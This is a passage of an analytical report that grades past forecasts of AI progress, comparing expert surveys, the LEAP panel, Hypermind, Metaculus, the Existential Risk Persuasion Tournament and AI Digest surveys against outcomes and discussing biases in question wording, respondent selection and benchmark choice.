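| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 5.5 | 55% | Robots fold clothes, but public demonstrations have been slower than people | Not shown |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 10 | 30% | In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a Beijing half marathon in about 50 minutes, faster than the human record | Met |
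| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | Robots assemble small designs, not any set | Not shown |

AI has therefore met 12 of the 32 tasks on a strict count and 23 on a lenient one. A grader can find how many the researchers expected by adding up their probabilities for the tasks. Researchers stated these directly in the "what probability" version. For the "which year" version, the figures below use probabilities that rise in a straight line between the three dates and stay at 90 percent after the 90 percent date.

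| Tasks | Number | Expected by 2026 ("what probability") | Expected by 2026 ("which year") | Met, strict | Met, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental, other than games | 22 | 7.9 | 11.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical | 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 18.4 | 12 | 23 |

The totals don't show whether the researchers tended to overshoot or undershoot, because both expected figures fall between the strict and lenient counts. The researchers overshot on games by either count, but undershot on the other mental tasks in most comparisons. The three physical tasks are too few to show a tendency either way.

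The forecasts about games may look too optimistic partly because labs moved on to language and code, whereas researchers in 2016 used games to measure progress. The survey asked whether a determined lab could beat the best Angry Birds players in under a year, and nobody knows the answer. If one could, the forecast was right, and grading it as a miss is a mistake.

The largest clear error was in the forecast for the Putnam contest. The median researcher expected AI to have an even chance of success after 35 years, but it took about nine, so the forecast was too long by a factor of almost four. Simon's chess forecast was too short by the same factor.

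Levermore's favorable score hasn't lasted. With the strict grades, the "what probability" answers have a Brier score of 0.25 and the "which year" answers 0.33. With the lenient grades, the scores are 0.35 and 0.30 respectively. Forecasting 50 percent for every task would have scored 0.25, and the researchers did no better in any of the four cases.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

People answered the two versions of the question differently, although both were about the same belief. The median respondent to the "which year" version gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years, compared with 30 percent for the median respondent to the other version.

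AI Impacts describes a consistent pattern in which people expect later dates when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. Levermore checked ten tasks and found the pattern common but not universal. A full comparison supports him. Fifteen tasks had an even chance at exactly ten years in the "which year" version. When people were instead asked for the probability within ten years, their answer was below 50 percent for seven of those tasks, exactly 50 for five and above 50 for three.

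The gap is larger for tasks that researchers thought were close. For six tasks, including StarCraft, laundry and bank calls, researchers asked to name a year gave exactly ten years as the point when AI would have a 90 percent chance of success. Those asked for the probability within ten years gave 40 to 70 percent. AI has achieved one of the six on a strict count and three on a lenient one, much closer to what the second group expected.

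Mentioning jobs changed the answers even more. The team asked some respondents about several occupations and then about all of them. These respondents gave a 50 percent chance of automating every occupation within 90 years, compared with 40 years for HLMI. Yet a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. When asked for the chance within 20 years, people gave 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation of jobs. The median estimate for automating AI research was 50 years, ten years later than for HLMI, even though HLMI could also do that research.

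The entry "AI researchers expect human-level machines in 2056" omits the survey question, whose wording could move the date by decades. It needs the exact question and, if the survey used two versions, the answers to both.

### How the dates for HLMI have moved

The survey team repeated its HLMI question in 2022 and 2023. To get one date from each survey, it fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the 2016 figure below differs from the simple median, which was 40 years.

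| Survey | People who replied | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of automating all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026. The report estimates that the wording of a question can shift a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The change from 2022 to 2023 is about that size, but the survey team used the same method both times, so wording is unlikely to explain it.

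None of these dates can be graded yet, and researchers may change their minds again. Quoting only the newest survey would hide the long period in which researchers expected a wait of about forty years.

The 2022 survey also repeated many of the narrow tasks, and some of the answers look worse than those from 2016. A critic of Levermore's grading pointed out that researchers put several tasks about five years away a few months before ChatGPT did them, and did the same for at least one task that AI had arguably already done. Respondents were probably judging work outside their own specialty, because the survey assigned tasks at random.

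### Who answers

About four in five of the researchers contacted in 2016 didn't reply. This biases the results only if those who replied had different views, and there is some evidence that they did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and that both traits were associated with earlier predicted dates for HLMI. The published date may therefore be earlier than the one the whole group would have given.

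Where respondents had studied made a bigger difference. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is more than three times the shift in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a modest change in the mix of respondents could move it by several years.

Weighting survey answers can correct for uneven response rates across traits that the organizers can look up, such as citations or country, but not for differences in interest. Researchers who find forecasts of human-level AI silly may be less likely to open the survey invitation, and no public database lists them.

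### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to avoid several of these problems. Its organizers chose experts whom policymakers would likely consult, using sources such as citation counts, conference papers and *Time* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. The panel launched with 339 experts.

LEAP pays people partly for accuracy, gives them criteria for judging each question, and weights the answers to match the original list of invitees. The weighting did not change its main results. But only 57 of the 1,640 people on its list from AI companies took part (about 3.5 percent), along with 11 percent of the policy researchers.

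Three of the panel's forecasts can be compared with results from 2026. In all three, AI did better than expected or seems very likely to have done so.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey round from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the round closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

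However, a reader pointed out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so 14 percent is about two problems and 33 percent is five. Each of the best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. For a model that solves five of the 15, the 95 percent confidence interval is 15 to 58 percent. The question also asked for the best score by any model, so one lucky run could raise the result. Forecasters could have allowed for that, so the forecast still counts as too low, but it is uncertain by how much.

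### Forecasts of how long AI can work

The second comparison uses a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with an 80 percent horizon of two hours should complete four out of five tasks that take an expert two hours.

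In a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |
| Result by May 8, 2026 (Anthropic's Mythos Preview) | 3.1 hours |

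AI had passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months to go. By June, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5, a newer model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

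According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. A rough projection at that rate takes the 80 percent horizon from 3.1 hours in May to about six in December, nearly twice the experts' forecast. Measurements at this length are very uncertain because the test has few long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A record should mark this forecast as probably too low and publish the interval with it.

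### The chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem

The third forecast was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one had been solved before 2026. Between August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of the other six or "substantially assist" in doing so.

| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
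|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | not given |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A year later, OpenAI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution in 88 hours. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

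The evidence for the Riemann proof is very strong. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance".

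The panel's rules could still delay the official answer. They require a credible report from the Clay institute that somebody has found a solution, and without one the answer is "No". If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have come about without it. The institute says its prize process is deliberately unhurried, and its rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

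A slow decision by the institute would greatly change the score. If the question resolves yes for 2027, the median forecast of 10 percent gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. If it resolves no only because the institute hasn't reported in time, the same forecast scores 0.01. A fair record should score the forecast on the mathematics and note the official answer separately, because the forecast was about what AI could do.

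Even then, one event settled all three deadlines, so the three forecasts amount to one piece of evidence, and the median expert may have been unlucky. The forecasters' reasons are more informative. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore or dismiss company claims, and one quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing. Several thought that today's language models could never do such work. A rival company produced the Navier–Stokes solution about 20 months after the DeepMind statement.

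### Why three early surprises aren't a verdict

The forecasts were too low in all three comparisons, but forecasts like these can only be proved wrong early if they are too low. The panel's other forecasts, such as those about data-center capacity, junior hiring, electricity use and sales of AI-discovered drugs, can't be checked yet. The better test will come at the end of 2026, when all the questions about that year can be settled together, including those that haven't made headlines.

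The experts have already shifted toward expecting faster progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first round that asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

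In the same round, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median date if that happened. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so it would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The date is also not directly comparable with the 2023 survey's 2047, because the panel defined AGI by non-physical work only.

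### The three-scenario question

The panel's most criticized question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI can outperform any freelance software engineer and write a prize-winning novel.

The question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, so their answer of 23 percent for "rapid" was not the probability of rapid progress. Someone who thinks there is a 23 percent chance that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will, should answer 23. So should someone who is certain that 23 percent will choose it, even though that person sees no chance that most of the panel will. Similarly, in an election, a candidate expected to win 55 percent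 of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its wording to say that experts expect 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious for a lower limit. It includes AI that can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected almost no progress had no scenario to pick. A member of the research team replied that people had to choose only the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that more scenarios would lengthen an already long survey. That reply is reasonable for people who read the instructions closely, but calling such a demanding scenario "slow" may have led others to raise their expectations. The survey gives no way to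 tell how many did.

The events of 2026 show another difficulty with grading the scenario forecast. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways, and scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs. AI has already gone beyond that in mathematics, but the robots in the same scenario may not have arrived. A panelist voting in 2030 will have to decide how to weigh an achievement like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis against a robot that is slow at washing dishes, and two panelists who agree on every fact could vote differently.

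## Forecasting tournaments and platforms

In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will have to judge which of three scenarios is closest to the facts, and its members may reasonably disagree. Organizers of forecasting tournaments try to leave less to opinion. Before anyone forecasts, they write down what will count as an answer, which source will supply it and on what date. Forecasters give probabilities, or ranges for numerical questions, and the organizers score them once the date arrives. Unlike tournament forecasters, respondents to the big surveys of AI researchers are not rewarded for accuracy.

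A good scoring rule also rewards people for saying what they believe, and prizes strengthen that incentive. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 percent chance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, saying 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90 percent to look bold gives a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Tournaments also reveal who is good at forecasting. According to Sarma and colleagues, a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who beat simple baselines by a wide margin. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at about 1.5 percent of entrants, all of them volunteers.

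Members of platforms such as Metaculus can change their forecasts until a question closes, so a record has to state which day's forecast was graded. Barnett (2021), in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, asked Metaculus members for the best score that AI would reach on the MATH benchmark by the end of 2024. The last crowd forecast was 95 percent, and the result was 94.8 percent. But the question had been open for three years, and by the end forecasters could look up scores close to the final result.

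### Hypermind's forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a site that pays for accurate forecasts, predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four tests by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the forecasts, offered $5,000 per test, or about $20 per person for each date.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
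|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Google published the MATH result, from its language model Minerva, on the day the question fell due. Until then the best score had been about 7 percent. The forecast of 12.7 percent was almost 38 points too low, but it would have been nearly six points too high if Google had published a day later.

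The error was in the same direction in later years. In the table below, "at least" marks dates for which an earlier result sets a minimum, because a record score can't fall.

| Date | 2021 forecast for MATH | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

Hypermind limited how wide a range its forecasters could enter, which may explain why they missed on MMLU. Eli Lifland, a skilled forecaster, thought there was a 40 percent chance that without the limit his own range would have included the MMLU result, but he was fairly sure that it would still have missed on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. The 2022 score on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of the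 group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts were too aggressive when he first saw them. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but nobody had collected their forecasts, so his evidence was his own reaction and what colleagues had told him. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless present the contest as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. They cite Steinhardt's remark that results fell in the "far right tail" of the forecasts, but he was referring only to the first-year Hypermind forecasters.

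In the second year, Steinhardt compared forecasts from several groups. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4. Steinhardt had already said publicly that the forecast looked too low, because he calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would reach 74.2 percent. His own forecast did much better, with the result at its 66th percentile, and *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* ranks the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of him. He suspected that experts did better than he expected partly because they put in more effort, writing down numbers with a little money at stake. The year before, he had judged them by hallway conversations.

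The second round also showed that the rules were unclear about whether a model could run code. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3 percent on MATH by writing and running its own code. Someone who had helped collect the human scores for the benchmark objected that the contests behind it ban calculators. That restriction appeared in a comment under Barnett's question, but may not have appeared in the question Steinhardt was using. Allowing code changed the score by about 15 points, which is more than the error in many of the forecasts.

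Another participant had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Forecasting a benchmark result can therefore partly mean forecasting when a company will publish a score it already has.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a much broader set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. Some were due to be answered within six months and others were more than six years away, and forecasters could win prize money. Prieto analyzed the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new papers in parts of machine learning, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

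Prieto calculated the outcome percentile of each result. If the crowd had no bias, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of results at or below each percentile and the share that an even spread would give. Across all 69 questions, this gap was small enough to be luck, so there was no evidence of bias overall.

The picture changed when Prieto separated the four kinds:

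- AI did better than the crowd expected on benchmarks.
- Computing hardware and paper counts grew less than expected.
- Economic measures also came in slightly low, but by an amount that chance could easily explain.

For each kind, Prieto averaged the percentiles and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval. The interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for hardware or papers, and it overlapped with that for economic measures by only two percentage points. Pooling the four kinds had hidden both errors.

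The pooled test is also weaker than "no evidence of bias" may suggest. With 69 results, the largest gap has to reach about 16 percentage points for the test to count it as significant. Prieto noticed that when the crowd was too optimistic, the result fell below the 10th percentile of its range more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If half of the results fell in the lower half of the crowd's ranges, and slightly more than half of those fell below the 10th percentile, about a quarter of all results would lie where a tenth should, and the test could still miss the excess.

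Prieto doubted that the hardware and paper questions had much to do with AI progress. Several hardware questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had none of the graphics chips used to train AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The finding that forecasters overestimated compute therefore applies to supercomputers and chip prices, not to the computing power that AI companies were buying. The grouping still matters because forecasters who overestimated growth in paper counts and underestimated progress on benchmarks can't simply have been pessimists.

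The crowd wasn't very accurate either. Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score that measures improvement over spreading probability evenly across the possible answers, so higher is better. The crowd's average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all number questions on the site, and about 30 percent of forecasts did worse than an even spread. Scores were no worse on questions with longer horizons and no better on those with more forecasters. In an earlier and smaller Metaculus contest on AI, which attracted top forecasters and AI safety experts, the average on number questions was 1.77. Prieto found no bias there, but only 34 questions had answers.

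### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Most of the threats lay decades ahead, so the organizers couldn't rely on accuracy alone to award prizes in time. They also rewarded people for writing arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

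*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which superforecasters and experts first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams. The organizers then merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were supposed to converge but didn't.

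By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
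| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50 percent, not 100, over many questions. By that standard, the experts gave the results about half the probability they should have, and the superforecasters about a fifth.

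The olympiad question doesn't quite belong with the others because it asked for the year in which AI would win gold. It has an answer already only because AI won early, which is the bias that Lehmann found on Metaculus. A similar question, about when somebody will publicly announce an advanced AI, is still open. Leaving out the olympiad question raises the averages to 12.2 percent for superforecasters and 30.0 percent for experts, both still far below 50. But a single generation of language models improved the scores on all three remaining tests, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence.

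Part of the superforecasters' error came from missing recent results. In the first stage, around the time Minerva scored 50 percent on MATH, they gave only a 5 percent chance that any system would beat 55 percent in 2024. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't heard about Minerva's result, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again, so the two contests weren't fully independent.

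The same people expected too much of green technology. Here the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their better record on AI may therefore come less from knowing the subject than from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, which happened to be right about AI in those years. However, the AI and climate experts were different people, and four AI questions and two green technology questions are too few to tell which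 explanation is right.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

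That comparison has little bearing on AI. The simple rules did well because many of the questions were about rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark. To learn whether forecasters improve on a trend line for AI, someone would have to score the AI questions separately, and four questions are too few to tell.

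Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose forecasts about later years deserve trust. Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament give some reason for caution about that use. Participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far was almost unrelated to how much risk they expected by 2100, so a good short-term record didn't favor either the worried or the unworried. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Leaving the verdict to one named person makes the question easy to settle, but it means participants are forecasting Bostrom's opinion rather than AI itself.

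### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, runs a yearly forecasting survey that, like a tournament, has written criteria, scores and a public ranking. The first edition ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 people (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The organizers recruited mostly through their newsletter and social media, so the participants were far from representative of AI researchers. According to the research group Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would have extremely bad consequences. Most participants with experience in AI had five years or less.

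In five questions, people predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. They could also give a range they were 80 percent sure would contain the result, and about 130 to 150 people did so for each benchmark. If they were well calibrated, 80 percent of those ranges should contain the result.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
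|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, but their FrontierMath forecast was right by accident. In the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24 percent, twelve times the previous best. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and roughly 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Combining the two groups produced the median of 40. In this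 case a record should keep the groups separate, because the first was forecasting from what was known in early December and the second had seen o3's score.

Some of the other errors weren't entirely the forecasters' fault. The organizers told them that the best score on Cybench was 35 percent, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. The forecasters therefore started from a figure that was ten points too low, and their forecasts ended up 20 points too low. The OSWorld result is also uncertain, because the benchmark's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and Epoch AI raised the final figure from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks.

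Forecasters expected a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than models reached. They reasoned that scores rise fast once models start to make progress on a benchmark, and that companies were training their models to do well on this one. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and can't fully explain why the score stopped at 81 percent. The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on the benchmark. It predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 percent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

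The largest miss was on the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calculated from the latest month. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that this can't account for the whole error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, and tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Only 58 percent of the ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

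Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. The pollster Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than 0.5 percent were naming computers or advancing technology. The median forecaster expected that share to reach 2 percent by the end of 2025, but it was about 0.6 percent. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a major public issue within the year.

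The survey also shows that a change in another organization's rules can make a question hard to grade. The organizers asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings for its own models in four areas. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues said they would leave two of the four questions unresolved, those on persuasion and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's final analysis leaves out persuasion but counts the weapons question as a yes, an outcome to which the median forecaster had given a 30 percent chance. The median forecasts on the three graded areas have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent each time, but the score is 0.14 if the weapons question is excluded.

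People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same. Their averages were −0.01 and +0.06 respectively, on a scale where higher was better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading would put the world on track for HLMI in 2030, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The similar scores undercut that reading, because people with later dates forecast benchmarks about as well. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of whether AI can do all of people's work.

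The 2026 edition closed on January 25. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps the people who use it, and the organizers will settle them after December 31. One question has a copy on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, where traders put about 53 percent on a doubling time of less than four months. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was a little over six months.

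### Benchmark questions and their biases

In the first Hypermind round, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the 2025 AI Digest survey, AI beat the median forecast on ten of twelve benchmark questions. This is weaker evidence that forecasters expect too little than it first appears, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and two of the ten results were almost exactly as forecast. A more general objection is that people choose benchmark questions in ways that favor fast progress.

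One reason is that organizers like tests on which AI does badly but might improve. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because no model could come close to doing well on it. New tests often have sudden early gains, because hardly anyone has yet tried hard to do well on them. One reader of Steinhardt's first results recalled that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7 to 49 percent within a year of its release. The jump on FrontierMath came within about a month of its release. A forecaster who knew this history could have given more weight to a large jump. A record of only new tests will contain more jumps than one that also covers tests from five years earlier.

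Companies also work harder on popular tests. Adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a system resists deliberate attempts to fool it, was the only test in Steinhardt's contest where progress fell short of the forecast. This worried Steinhardt because it suggested that capabilities were improving faster than safety. It also fits the idea that scores rise faster on popular tests.

The objection has less force for errors measured in points, where the scale itself creates a bias. A record score can't go down. When the record on MATH was 6.9 percent, a forecast of 12.7 could be too high by at most 5.8 points but too low by as many as 87. Near the top of the scale the limits reverse, so a forecast of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified could be too low by at most 12 points and too high by as many as 33. A tournament that asks mostly about new and difficult tests will have large underestimates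 and small overestimates even if its forecasters have no bias. Outcome percentiles avoid this problem because they depend on where the result falls in the forecaster's own range. Prieto's percentiles for benchmarks still pointed to underestimation, so the scale alone doesn't explain the pattern, although the choice of tests still might.

Questions that are easy to settle may also involve tasks that are easier for AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* argues that the clear-cut questions in tournaments don't resemble the messiness of real decisions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a midyear check on personal forecasts, Cotra acknowledged a related problem. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which made them "disproportionately easier for AI systems". By August 2026, several systems had perfect scores at that year's mathematical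 olympiad, but there was no clear public case of an AI agent organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish. Cotra had given both tasks an 80 percent chance. Olympiad questions and marking schemes are easy to write, while a party requires people to reply to invitations and someone to judge whether the food was adequate, and a model can't practice on thousands of parties.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025, predicting barely half of it. Revenue depends on customers, not a marking scheme, so this result counts against the strongest version of the objection. If tests were simply the wrong place to look, forecasters should have overestimated everything outside them. Benchmark questions probably do exaggerate how far forecasters underestimate AI in general, but nobody can say by how much until someone asks forecasters questions that someone else chose.

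A tournament could list every AI benchmark published in a given year, draw 30 at random, and ask forecasters to predict the best score on each after one and three years, including on benchmarks that nobody has used since. It could choose its other questions the same way, drawing jobs, prices or products at random from an official statistical list. Many of the results would be dull, but the present record lacks results of that kind.

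### Forecasts on either side of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The money and attention that followed changed what forecasters expected and what companies could do, so it matters whether each contest's forecasts and answers came before or after that date.

| Contest | When people forecast | When the answers came due |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, first round | August 2021 | June 2022, before ChatGPT |
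| Metaculus tournament | From 2019 or later, until each question closed | Mostly before ChatGPT or shortly after it |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT |
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | End of 2025, after ChatGPT |

The first Hypermind round shows that forecasters were already underestimating progress on language tests before the boom, so ChatGPT is unlikely to fully explain the underestimates in the later tournament. Participants in that tournament stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. They could not react to the release, which raised spending on AI, but they were scored on the progress that spending paid for. A forecast made in January 2023 would probably have been much closer, but it would have shown less about how people forecast when nothing dramatic has just happened.

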